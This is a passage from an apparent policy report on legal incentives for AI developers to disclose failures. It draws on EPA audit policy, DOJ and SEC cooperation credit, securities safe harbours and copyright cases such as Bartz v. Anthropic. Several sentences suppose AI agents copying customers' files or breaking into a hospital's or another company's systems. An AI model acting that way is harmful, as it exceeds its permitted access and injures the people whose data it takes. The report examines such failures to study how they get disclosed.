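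In October, the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer breaches. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that fines could reach 3% of yearly sales, although the AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. The Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

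The Commission is examining the breaches themselves and has not announced an investigation or a fine, so the case does not show that the companies were penalised for their openness. If they had stayed silent, victims might have reported the breaches. Finding out whether disclosure left the companies worse off would require comparing their treatment with that of a developer that hid a similar breach until someone else exposed it. If the Commission does impose fines, other developers will learn more from whether it gives credit for disclosure than from the investigation itself.

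### What companies tell investors

A broader study suggests that companies rarely report AI incidents themselves. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared public databases of AI incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They identified 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. In half of these, the filings never mentioned the type of risk that had occurred. The companies reported only 33 of the incidents themselves (1.7%).

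Companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of cases involving broad social harms, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies are more likely to mention a harm in filings when someone can make them pay for it, which is rarely possible with disinformation.

Companies disclosed most where they had most to lose, but this does not necessarily contradict the theory, because warning investors that AI might make mistakes is very different from admitting that a particular system hurt someone. A general warning can protect a company from investors who later claim it misled them, while an admission may help victims sue. Even when a filing had already covered the type of risk involved in an incident, the company's next filing usually left the wording unchanged or revised it only in general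 terms.

Companies may be silent because they fear lawsuits, or because the incidents are too small to require disclosure. SEC rules require companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a $50 million incident may be too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. The study looked at what companies disclosed but not at what the incidents cost them, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also leaves out private developers such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The databases rely on media coverage, so they also miss the failures that nobody has found, which matter most here.

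## Credit for self-reporting in environmental and financial regulation

Since the 1990s, several American regulators have reduced penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. A factory manager deciding whether to order an environmental audit faces much the same choice as an AI developer deciding whether to read its logs, because either could produce evidence against the company. Companies have used these programmes thousands of times, so there is a record of what they report when offered lower penalties.

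### The EPA's Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995. According to the revised text, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), a civil penalty has one part that recovers what the company saved by breaking the rule and a gravity-based part that punishes the violation according to its seriousness. The EPA waives the whole gravity-based part for a company that meets nine conditions, and it generally does not recommend prosecuting that company.

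Suppose a plant skips $50,000 of required tests and the gravity-based penalty is $200,000. If inspectors discover the violation, the plant owes $250,000. If the plant discovers it through its own audit and reports it, it owes only the $50,000 it saved. A plant that reports a violation it found without an audit or a compliance system can get 75% off the gravity-based penalty, so it would owe $100,000. The EPA recovers the savings because otherwise a company that complied late would have an advantage over competitors that complied on time.

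In addition to systematic discovery, the conditions require the company to report the violation within 21 days and before an inspector or a plaintiff identifies it. The company must correct the violation, repair any damage, prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. Repeat violations do not qualify.

Two other conditions would matter if a legislature copied the policy for AI. The discovery must be voluntary, so a company gets no credit for violations it finds through legally required monitoring. An AI developer that found a violation through a mandatory safety test would pay the full penalty. The policy also excludes violations that cause serious harm or may present an imminent danger, which are the failures the public most needs to hear about.

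Many states went further than the EPA by adopting audit privilege laws, which keep a company's audit report out of legal proceedings, or immunity laws, which spare a company civil penalties for violations it discloses. Arlen and Kraakman counted at least 18 states with some form of audit privilege by the end of 1996. The EPA opposed both kinds of law. It promised only not to routinely request audit reports to start investigations, and it kept the right to request them if it had independent evidence of a violation.

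The law professor David Dana made the case against immunity in *The Perverse Incentives of Environmental Audit Immunity* (1996). A company that can avoid penalties by confessing later has less reason to spend money on preventing violations now. The economist Sarah Stafford later built a simple model of this trade-off, which appears in Stafford (2005), *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*

Suppose a plant that spends nothing on compliance has a 50% chance of committing a violation, and inspectors have a 20% chance of catching it. Being caught costs $100,000 in fines and clean-up, so ignoring the rule costs $10,000 on average, and the plant complies if it can do so for less. Now the regulator lets a plant that reports its own violation pay a total of $8,000, including clean-up, and an audit costs $2,000. Auditing and reporting any violation then costs $6,000 on average. A plant that used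 to comply for $8,000 now saves money by waiting for its audit to find a problem. The change also leads plants that ignored the rule because compliance would cost them $15,000 to audit and clean up their violations.

The discount therefore gets more violations corrected, but it cannot by itself persuade more plants to comply in the first place. Dana's objection is strongest if many plants resemble the first one, or if the harm is hard to undo. An AI developer cannot retrieve every copy of its stolen files the way a company can dig up a leaking tank. The objection is weaker if inspectors use the time that self-reporting saves them to inspect the other plants more often, because those plants are then more likely to be caught if they break the rules.

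### Why companies came forward

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the policy to disclose violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In an EPA survey of users, 88% said they would use it again, but the survey left out the companies that had decided not to disclose, which were the great majority. About 1,500 facilities disclosed a violation in 2005, when the EPA regulated about 1.1 million and inspected or evaluated 21,000 (Stafford, 2008, *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*).

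Inspectors found violations at about a third of the hazardous waste facilities they visited in 2001, according to *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007). They choose places where they expect trouble, so the true rate was probably lower. Most facilities that did not report themselves may have had no violations, but the true rate would have to be far below a third to match the one facility in 2,000 that came forward.

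In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) compared facilities that used the Audit Policy with others under the same regulations. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) summarises their finding that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for extra scrutiny. Regulators had to spend heavily on enforcement to get self-reports. This fits the earlier example in which an AI developer searches for failures only if outsiders have a good chance of finding them anyway.

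State immunity laws also increased disclosure, but privilege laws had no measurable effect. In Stafford's data on about 631,000 hazardous waste facilities, a typical facility had a 0.02% chance of disclosing a violation in 2001, and an immunity law roughly doubled that chance. Stafford suggests that privilege makes an audit less risky but gives the company no direct reason to report what it finds. Companies in privilege states may have audited more and quietly fixed the problems, which would not appear in these figures. For the biggest producers of hazardous waste, the estimated effect of immunity was similar but no longer statistically significant.

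This is a reason to doubt that confidentiality alone would produce many AI incident reports. A developer that can keep its red-team notes out of court may well do more red-teaming, but it still needs an incentive to disclose the results.

### Serious violations or paperwork

Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico examined the disclosures from 1994 to 1999 in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) and found that most were minor. According to Stafford, more than 90% were failures to file reports or keep records. Pfaff and Sanchirico also found that the disclosed violations were less serious than those the EPA discovered itself, as measured by the fines such violations carried before any discount.

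Even a paperwork violation can endanger people, as when a plant fails to tell local officials about a large store of toxic chemicals and emergency crews have to respond to a fire there. Some companies also disclosed illegal shipments of hazardous waste and missing pollution controls. But the EPA waived all penalties in 97% of the disclosures from 2001 to 2005 for which Stafford had penalty data. The agency gives up its claim to what a company saved by violating the rules only if the savings are insignificant, so most of these violations probably saved the companies very little.

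The policy's terms explain much of this. Violations that do serious harm do not qualify, and the discount is worth least when breaking the rule was most profitable. If a $100,000 penalty includes $5,000 that the company saved by breaking the rule, disclosure can cut the penalty by up to $95,000. If it includes $80,000 of such savings, disclosure can cut it by at most $20,000. Audits may also be better at finding missing forms than hidden leaks.

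Pfaff and Sanchirico raised the possibility that companies report small violations to distract regulators from large ones. An AI developer could likewise report a late safety document but not disclose that a model had copied customers' files. Counting disclosures would make a self-reporting programme look successful even if this were happening, so an AI regulator would need to compare the seriousness of the violations developers report with that of the violations outsiders discover.

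### Fewer inspections and better behaviour

EPA inspectors seem to have inspected companies less often after they reported their own violations, although the agency never promised this. Stafford estimated how a disclosure in 2001 affected the chance of an inspection in 2002. For a typical facility, the chance fell from 1.87% to 0.04%, and the average reduction across all facilities was about four-fifths. The chance fell most for facilities with past violations, from a typical 15.33% to almost zero.

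The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. Only 325 of the facilities had disclosed anything. Facilities also disclose because they expect an inspection, and to correct for this, Stafford had to assume that state immunity laws affect inspections only through disclosures. That assumption would be wrong if states that pass such laws are also more relaxed about inspecting, although she found no sign of a direct link between the laws and inspections.

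Toffel and Short studied air pollution rules instead and also found fewer inspections after disclosure. In the 2007 version of their study, however, facilities with clean records gained the most, the opposite of Stafford's result. Different officials enforce the two sets of rules, and some may take a disclosure as a sign of honesty while others take it as confirmation of what they already suspected.

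It is harder to establish whether the disclosers deserved this trust. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared facilities that disclosed violations with similar ones that did not. Those that reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance, and Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter enforcement was warranted. An earlier version of the study found fewer accidental toxic releases among self-policing facilities with clean records, but not among those with a history of problems.

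This pattern would appear if disclosure mainly identified managers who were already determined to improve. A new environmental director might order an audit, report the results and also replace the old valves. Matching on past records cannot fully separate the director's influence from the policy's. Stafford's 2005 study avoided part of this problem by comparing compliance with hazardous waste rules before and after the policy began, and it found no significant effect of the federal policy overall. But so few facilities took part that even a large improvement among them would hardly change the national figures.

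Self-reports can help a regulator decide where to look, even if the penalty discount changes few companies' behavior. But Stafford showed that a company might report an accidental violation to earn fewer inspections, then break other rules deliberately. She did not think this mattered much for the EPA, because very few facilities disclosed violations and inspectors ignored most of the others anyway. Such abuse would matter more for frontier AI, where a regulator might oversee only a handful of developers. However, a regulator that seldom inspects developers has few inspections to give up in exchange for a report.

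### Cooperation credit in criminal and securities cases

The US Sentencing Guidelines for organisations, which took effect in 1991, use a formula to give credit for cooperation. A court starts with a base fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence, usually measured by the gain or loss, and multiplies it by numbers that depend on a culpability score. The table shows the results for a company with a base fine of $10 million and the standard starting score of five.

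| What the company did | Score | Fine range ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that earns credit | 5 | 10–20 |
| Cooperated and accepted responsibility | 3 | 6–12 |
| Had an effective compliance programme | 2 | 4–8 |
| Also reported promptly, or did so without a programme | 0 or less | 0.5–2 |

The last row assumes that the company also cooperated and accepted responsibility. A company gets far more credit for reporting than for having a programme. In this example, a company that reports its crime gets no extra credit for its programme, though it may have found the crime through the programme.

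This is a composite regime of the kind that Arlen and Kraakman favour, but they judged that the guidelines did not give companies adequate incentives to monitor, investigate and report. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that courts had given credit for a compliance programme to only 11 of nearly 5,000 organisations sentenced over three decades. This is partly because companies with good programmes are less likely to reach sentencing, since they may never commit a crime and prosecutors may let them off if they do.

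The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) left more to its own judgement. In 2001 it decided not to act against Seaboard, a food and shipping company, after an accountant at a subsidiary had hidden errors in the books. The SEC explained in a report that it had considered how well Seaboard policed itself, whether it reported the problem, what it did to put things right and how fully it cooperated. These became known as the Seaboard factors, though the SEC did not specify in the report how much weight each carried.

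In *SEC Enforcement: Does Forthright Disclosure and Cooperation Really Matter?* (2012), the accounting scholar Rebecca Files tested whether the SEC rewards disclosure and cooperation by studying companies that had corrected their published accounts. Those that cooperated were more likely to face SEC sanctions, possibly because their cooperation helped the SEC build a case. But cooperation and forthright disclosure were associated with lower monetary penalties.

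Both effects matter to a company deciding whether to come forward. If cooperation raised the chance of a sanction from 10% to 20% and cut the average penalty from $10 million to $6 million, the company's expected penalty would rise from $1 million to $1.2 million. (These figures are illustrative, not Files's estimates.) Companies may also cooperate mainly when the SEC already has strong evidence, in which case cooperation would be correlated with more sanctions without causing them. Every company in the study had already told the public that its accounts were wrong, so the results provide little evidence about whether credit persuades a company to look for a problem that nobody suspects.

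### The Justice Department's policy in 2026

On 10 March 2026, the US Department of Justice (DOJ) adopted a single Corporate Enforcement Policy for all corporate crimes except antitrust violations, which have their own leniency programme. *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, sets out the details. The table applies the policy to a company that would otherwise face a fine of $100 million, the bottom of its range under the Sentencing Guidelines.

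| What the company did | Outcome | Fine ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported voluntarily, cooperated fully and fixed the problem, with no aggravating circumstances | No prosecution | 0 |
| Did the same, but reported too late or had aggravating circumstances | Usually an agreement not to prosecute, lasting under three years, with no outside monitor | 25–50 |
| Did not report, but cooperated | Prosecutors decide | 50 or more |

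A company in the top row must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate the victims, as DOJ's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* confirms. In a 2013 interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen explained why such payments are essential. If companies paid nothing after reporting a crime, they could set up bonuses that encouraged crime, report it and keep the profits.

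A company that returns the profits from the frauds it reports may still profit from fraud overall. Suppose employees commit four frauds that each earn the company $10 million, and its investigators find and report two. The company gives back $20 million and keeps $20 million from the two that nobody found. Arlen and Kraakman's formula would prevent this by charging the company more than the harm caused by each wrong it reports.

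Under the policy, a company can still avoid prosecution after a whistleblower contacts the DOJ if it reports the misconduct itself within a reasonable time, up to a limit of 120 days. This gives the company a reason to investigate an employee's tip quickly instead of hoping that it comes to nothing.

But the policy is less certain in serious cases. Prosecutors may overlook aggravating circumstances, such as severe harm, misconduct that was widespread within the company or a recent conviction, but a company cannot count on that. The previous version, from May 2025, required prosecutors to recommend a 75% reduction for cooperative companies that narrowly missed the top category. The 2026 version lets them choose a reduction between 50% and 75%. In the example, a company that reports too late could now pay $50 million, the same as one that never reported but cooperated well. The late reporter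 would still have a better chance of avoiding a conviction and a monitor. Debevoise also notes that companies that do not report can sometimes escape prosecution under other DOJ policies.

Arlen told Corporate Crime Reporter in 2023 that companies need a large and predictable benefit for reporting, and that the DOJ's credit was "still not predictable enough". A single department-wide policy helps, because a company no longer has to guess which office's rules will apply. But prosecutors' priorities keep changing. Under a later memo, prosecutors must give great weight to a new list of factors in corporate fraud cases, such as threats to national security (Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*). Under another recent memo, prosecutors in the department's new Fraud Division must also follow the department-wide policies (MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching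 orders for corporate investigations*).

It is too early to say whether the policy has led more companies to report themselves. Campus Eye Management, a New Jersey optometry business, became the first healthcare company to avoid charges under it, according to Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy*. In October, the government also began a pilot for healthcare companies that report their own violations of the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. These companies may be able to pay less than half the usual fines, according to Appel's (2026) *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations*.

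Even years of data might not show whether credit for self-reporting works. Arlen pointed out in 2013 that more convictions can mean either more crime or more enforcement. A rise in self-reports is just as ambiguous. She also said that lawyers often advise companies not to report, because the government is unlikely to find out. In her view, better credit has to come with better detection, including stronger whistleblower programmes.

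For AI developers, the DOJ policy matters only if a failure involves a crime, and many harmful failures do not. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, prosecutors might open a criminal investigation, but they would usually have to show that a person or the company had the required state of mind. Telling only a regulator or a state government also generally does not count as voluntary disclosure to the DOJ, although prosecutors can make an exception for a report made in good faith. A developer that sends an incident report only to a state AI regulator may therefore get no credit from federal prosecutors.

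### A safe harbour for forecasts

A company that makes forecasts to investors can be sued for an honest prediction that turns out wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts of next year's sales. A company is protected from private lawsuits if it labels the forecast as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. It is also protected if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Many courts treat either condition as sufficient, so a good warning can protect even a forecast that the managers did not believe. The safe harbour does not cover statements of past or present fact or forecasts made in initial public offerings, and it does not apply to enforcement by the SEC.

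Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*. In the year after the law passed, more of these companies published forecasts of earnings and sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies at higher risk of being sued, which suggests that the law contributed to it.

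But the same law made securities suits harder to bring, so the safe harbour may not account for the whole effect. Technology companies were also growing fast in the mid-1990s and had good news to share. The comparison between companies with high and low litigation risk rules out this explanation only if good news was equally common in both groups.

Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies sued by their shareholders responded by cutting back on the kinds of disclosure that could get them sued again. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* covers 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005, all after the safe harbour took effect.

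These findings are compatible because a legal protection can encourage companies in general to disclose information, even though a company that has just been through an expensive lawsuit may not trust it. Companies that are sued are also unusual in that many have just suffered a collapse in their share price, and their managers may publish fewer forecasts because they no longer know what to expect.

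Later studies used legal changes that individual companies did not choose, and found opposite effects of litigation risk on disclosure. In *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (2018), Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang found that companies published more forecasts and wrote longer discussions of their results after state laws made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf. In *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019), Joel Houston and colleagues used three other legal events and found that companies published fewer forecasts when litigation risk fell and more when it rose.

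The type of lawsuit may explain the difference. A company that knows of bad news can often reduce its exposure to a securities class action by announcing the news early, because fewer investors then buy shares at an inflated price. Lowering the risk of such a suit therefore removes a reason to disclose. In suits against directors over how they run the company, a forecast may mostly give the plaintiffs more material, so lowering the risk makes disclosure safer. Neither study was designed to test this explanation. If it is right, the effect of liability on disclosure depends on whether a company is more likely to be sued for what it says or for what it leaves out.

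If a wrong forecast could be used against it, an AI developer may prefer not to publish its assessment that a new model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. A safe harbour like the one for forecasts made to investors might get more of these assessments published, although it would reward developers for attaching warnings rather than for making accurate assessments or safe models. It would not protect a report that an AI agent broke into a hospital's records last month, because that is a statement of fact.

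## Copyright liability and the choice of training data

Many of the books, articles and songs that AI developers train on are under copyright, which gives authors and publishers the exclusive right to reproduce their works. An American court can award a sum within a fixed range for each work that a developer copies unlawfully. A developer can therefore estimate the cost of obtaining training data carelessly better than the cost of releasing a model carelessly.

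### Four ways to get the data

A developer that wants to train on a novel can license it from the publisher. This gives the firmest legal protection, but the developer has to find the copyright owner and agree on a price, and the owner can refuse. The developer can instead buy a printed copy and scan it, which doesn't require anyone's agreement. It can also scrape (copy automatically) any parts of the novel on public web pages, at almost no cost, or download the whole book from a pirate library such as LibGen, which is free and fast.

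Clearing a work means making sure the developer may lawfully use it, for example by getting a licence or checking that the copyright has expired. American developers may not always need a licence, because the doctrine of fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. They decide case by case, so a developer may not learn whether its copying was lawful until years after it trained the model.

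### What each work can cost

A copyright owner who wins in court can claim either its actual losses and the infringer's profits, or statutory damages. The table shows the range of statutory damages per work and for a developer that infringed 500,000 works.

| Type of infringer | Award per work | Total for 500,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent (had no reason to think it was infringing) | $200–30,000 | $100 million–15 billion |
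| Ordinary | $750–30,000 | $375 million–15 billion |
| Wilful (knew, or recklessly ignored the risk) | $750–150,000 | $375 million–75 billion |

These damages give developers two reasons to take care. A developer pays for each work it infringes, so every work it clears reduces what it could owe. The maximum is also five times as high for knowing infringement.

But wilfulness doesn't raise the minimum, and the three ranges overlap so much that a court could award $3,000 per work in any of them. The judge or jury has wide discretion within each range. Three juries heard the case of Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who had shared 24 songs online, and awarded $9,250, $80,000 and $62,500 per song for the same conduct. If a developer had cleared all but 25,000 of its works and a jury awarded $80,000 for each of those, it would owe $2 billion. That is more than the $1.5 billion owed by a developer that cleared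 none of its 500,000 works and paid $3,000 for each.

The innocent tier gives a careful developer little protection, because a copyright notice on the copy it used normally rules this tier out, and nearly every published book carries a notice. Statutory damages are also generally available only if the owner registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement or within three months of publication. Otherwise the owner has to prove actual losses, which may be small. Two developers that behave equally badly can therefore owe very different amounts, depending on whether the owners registered their works in time.

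### Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in California. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It later spent millions of dollars on printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic used the books and how it got them. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that he found training to be fair use, but not building a pirate library. Alsup also accepted the scanning of purchased books, because each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for. Keeping pirated copies permanently was infringement, even if the company might later train on some of them. He added that buying a book after pirating it would not remove the liability, though it might reduce the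 damages.

Alsup then let the authors sue on behalf of other owners, and the parties settled in August 2025 before a trial on damages. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) approves a $1.5 billion payment by Anthropic for 482,460 works. That is about $3,000 per work before costs and fees, or four times the statutory minimum. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works.

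Some owners objected that $3,000 per work was too little when the maximum was $150,000. The judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, replied that the authors might have lost at trial. A multi-billion-dollar verdict also might not have survived, because courts have questioned whether very large statutory awards to large classes violate the defendant's right to due process. That concern weakens the grading of damages by conduct, because a developer can reasonably expect that no court would make it pay anything close to the maximum for wilful infringement, which for Anthropic would have been $72 billion.

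The settlement's list is much shorter than seven million, partly because the settlement covers only registered books and partly because many of the files were duplicates. The $1.5 billion comes to about $210 for each of the seven million files.

Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic was to pay in four instalments, ending with $450 million in September 2027 (AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*). Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the company's stock market flotation in November 2026 made that last instalment due within 30 days. The first payments to owners, $2,203.56 per work, went out in the last week of November (Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, 2026). They are about 70% of the total for each work, and the rest will follow Anthropic's final payment.

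The case gives developers a strong reason to buy books rather than pirate them. If buying and scanning cost $30 per book, Anthropic could have obtained every work on the list lawfully for about $14.5 million, roughly 1% of the settlement. The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and does not give it a licence. The owners gave up only their claims over past copying, so they can still sue over the model's outputs or any later copying.

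A developer in a hurry might still choose piracy. The settlement equals less than 2% of the $81.3 billion flotation, so $3,000 per book could look cheap to a company that thinks a few months' head start will determine who wins the market. But Anthropic told the court that it had not trained any of its commercially released models on the two pirated collections at issue, so it may have gained little from them.

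### Whether lawful acquisition changed the outcome

Under *Bartz*, the source of a copy is decisive, but other courts have focused on different questions. The table compares the main decisions on training data.

| Case | How the developer got the works | Outcome | Did lawful acquisition matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (US, 2025) | Bought some, pirated others | Training and scanning were fair use, the pirate library was not | Yes |
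| *Kadrey v. Meta* (US, 2025) | Pirated them | Fair use, because the authors had too little evidence of market harm | No |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (US appeal, 2026) | Used a contractor with access to them | Not fair use, because Ross was building a competing product | No |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany, 2025) | Not the central issue | Infringement, because the model had memorised song lyrics | No |
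| *Like Company v. Google* (EU, 2026, adviser's opinion only) | No evidence that it trained on them | Training claims inadmissible, but the exception for data mining requires lawful access | Probably, in later cases |

Two days after the *Bartz* decision, Judge Vince Chhabria in the same federal district ruled for Meta, although Meta had taken the books from pirate libraries. He thought the downloading had to be judged in light of its purpose, which was training. He also suggested other authors could win if they proved that AI-written books were flooding their market. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both judges decided only on the evidence before them. In May 2025, the US Copyright Office had likewise concluded that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not.

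Ross Intelligence lost its fair use defence even though it had not used a pirate library. It wanted to build a search engine for court opinions and asked for a licence to Westlaw, but Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, would not sell one to a competitor. Ross then hired a contractor, which used Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of legal points) to write about 25,000 training memos. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a federal appeals court held that the copying was not fair use because Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

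The Third Circuit's ruling for Thomson Reuters against Ross was the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, published Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) takes the opposing view, arguing that Westlaw's headnotes should not have been protected by copyright and that the ruling harms fair use. Ross's product only retrieved passages from existing judicial opinions, so a developer whose model writes new text can argue that its purpose is different.

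A decision is pending in a much larger case in New York, where publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If every work qualified for statutory damages, the ordinary minimum would total $8.1 billion. The US government told the judge that training should not expose developers to broad infringement liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

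In European law, permission to copy depends more directly on access. A 2019 directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if the works are lawfully accessible and the owner has not opted out. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the EU's Court of Justice in November on a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. He thought the court should not answer the questions about training, because nothing suggested that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but he provisionally thought that the directive's exception can cover training. He also thought that a chatbot could infringe publishers' rights if it got its answers by scraping past a paywall (Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). The court has not yet ruled and doesn't have to follow his advice.

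A careful developer may struggle to tell who has opted out. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) says that there is no agreed standard for opting out and that developers ignore existing tools such as robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. It recommends a standard and an EU register. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, argues that an opt-out is better than making developers license every work, but agrees that it needs standard, machine-readable notices.

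Lawful acquisition therefore reduces a developer's risk of paying damages but doesn't eliminate it. It is often still worthwhile, because buying a book costs far less than the damages. If buying a book cut the chance of having to pay $3,000 from 80% to 30%, it would reduce expected damages by $1,500 per book. On those figures, a $5,000 licence would not be worth buying even if it removed the risk completely.

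### A developer that clears 95% of its works

Suppose a developer trains on 500,000 works. It spends $40 million clearing them and succeeds with 95%, which leaves 25,000 uncleared. A careless competitor uses the same works and clears none. The table assumes both must pay for every uncleared work.

| Remedy ($ million) | Total cost, clears 95% | Total cost, clears nothing |
|---|---|---|
| $750 per uncleared work | 59 | 375 |
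| $3,000 per uncleared work | 115 | 1,500 |
| Loss of a $1 billion model if any work is uncleared | 1,040 | 1,000 |

At $3,000 per work, the careful developer pays damages of $75 million and its competitor pays $1.5 billion. Clearing would be worth its cost even if the owners had only a 3% chance of winning. As under strict liability, the developer saves money by taking care even though the damages don't depend on how hard it tried.

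If a court takes away the whole model when even one work is uncleared, the careful developer loses as much as the careless one and has spent $40 million for nothing. This is the flat penalty from the discussion of marginal deterrence. The developer could save its model only by clearing every work, and it would spend up to $1 billion to do so if that were possible.

A developer often can't leave out every uncleared work, because it doesn't know which ones they are. Most are mistakes, such as a book licensed from a publisher that no longer held the rights, or an article that somebody had copied onto another website without permission. If each uncleared work had a one in 10,000 chance of causing the developer to lose its model, 25,000 of them would create a 92% chance of losing it, and clearing 95% would save only about $42 million overall. Cutting the number to 500 would reduce the chance to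 about 5%. The threat of losing the model therefore gives a developer little incentive to clear most works unless it can clear nearly all of them.

American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies and of the equipment used to make them. In a 2021 privacy case, the Federal Trade Commission went further and made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. But in *Bartz*, the court refused an objector's request to have Anthropic's models deleted, because this went beyond the settlement. A court that weighed the harm to both sides could reserve deletion for developers that made no serious attempt to clear their data. The careful developer would then pay $115 million, as under ordinary damages, while its competitor could lose its model as well as the $1.5 billion.

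### How openness can invite lawsuits

Copyright owners cannot sue over copying they don't know about. When Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023, it disclosed that the training data included Books3, a collection of pirated books. Authors cited this disclosure when they sued Meta that July. The Llama 2 paper, published less than two weeks later, described the training data only as a new mix of publicly available data. The lawsuit came too late to fully explain the change, but it gave other developers a good reason to disclose less about their training data.

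In the 500,000-work example, suppose owners have a 90% chance of collecting $3,000 per uncleared work from a developer that publishes its sources, and a 5% chance from one that keeps them secret.

| Expected total cost ($ million) | Sources published | Sources secret |
|---|---|---|
| Clears 95% | 107.5 | 43.75 |
| Clears nothing | 1,350 | 75 |

A careful developer that publishes its sources expects to pay more than a careless one that hides them, because honesty makes the remaining mistakes easier to find. Searching for failures creates the same problem. If both developers hide their sources, the careful one is only $31 million better off. If the law makes both publish, both pay more, but the careless one pays far more, so the careful developer's advantage grows to more than $1.2 billion.

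California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data, including whether the data contain copyrighted works and whether they bought or licensed any of the data. But a developer can comply without naming individual books, so an author may still not know whether to sue. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would override the law for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

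The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, partly to help copyright owners enforce their rights. Under the official template, developers list the main public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, but not individual works. Large publishers will usually be able to find their domains in such a summary, but a small one such as Like Company may not. Its claim about training has so far failed for lack of evidence that its content was used.

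Even a vague summary can help. If it raised the owners' chance of collecting from 5% to 10%, the careful developer's advantage in the example would increase from $31 million to over $100 million. A careless developer would also have more reason to leave its worst sources out of the summary, so someone would need to check the summaries.

Disclosure could also be confidential. In a separate case about Belgian law, Szpunar thought governments may require online services to give publishers the information they need to work out payment, if the publishers keep it secret (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026)). That case did not concern AI training, but a similar rule could let owners check whether a developer used their works, while keeping competitors from learning how it built its model.

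### Damages and the market for licences

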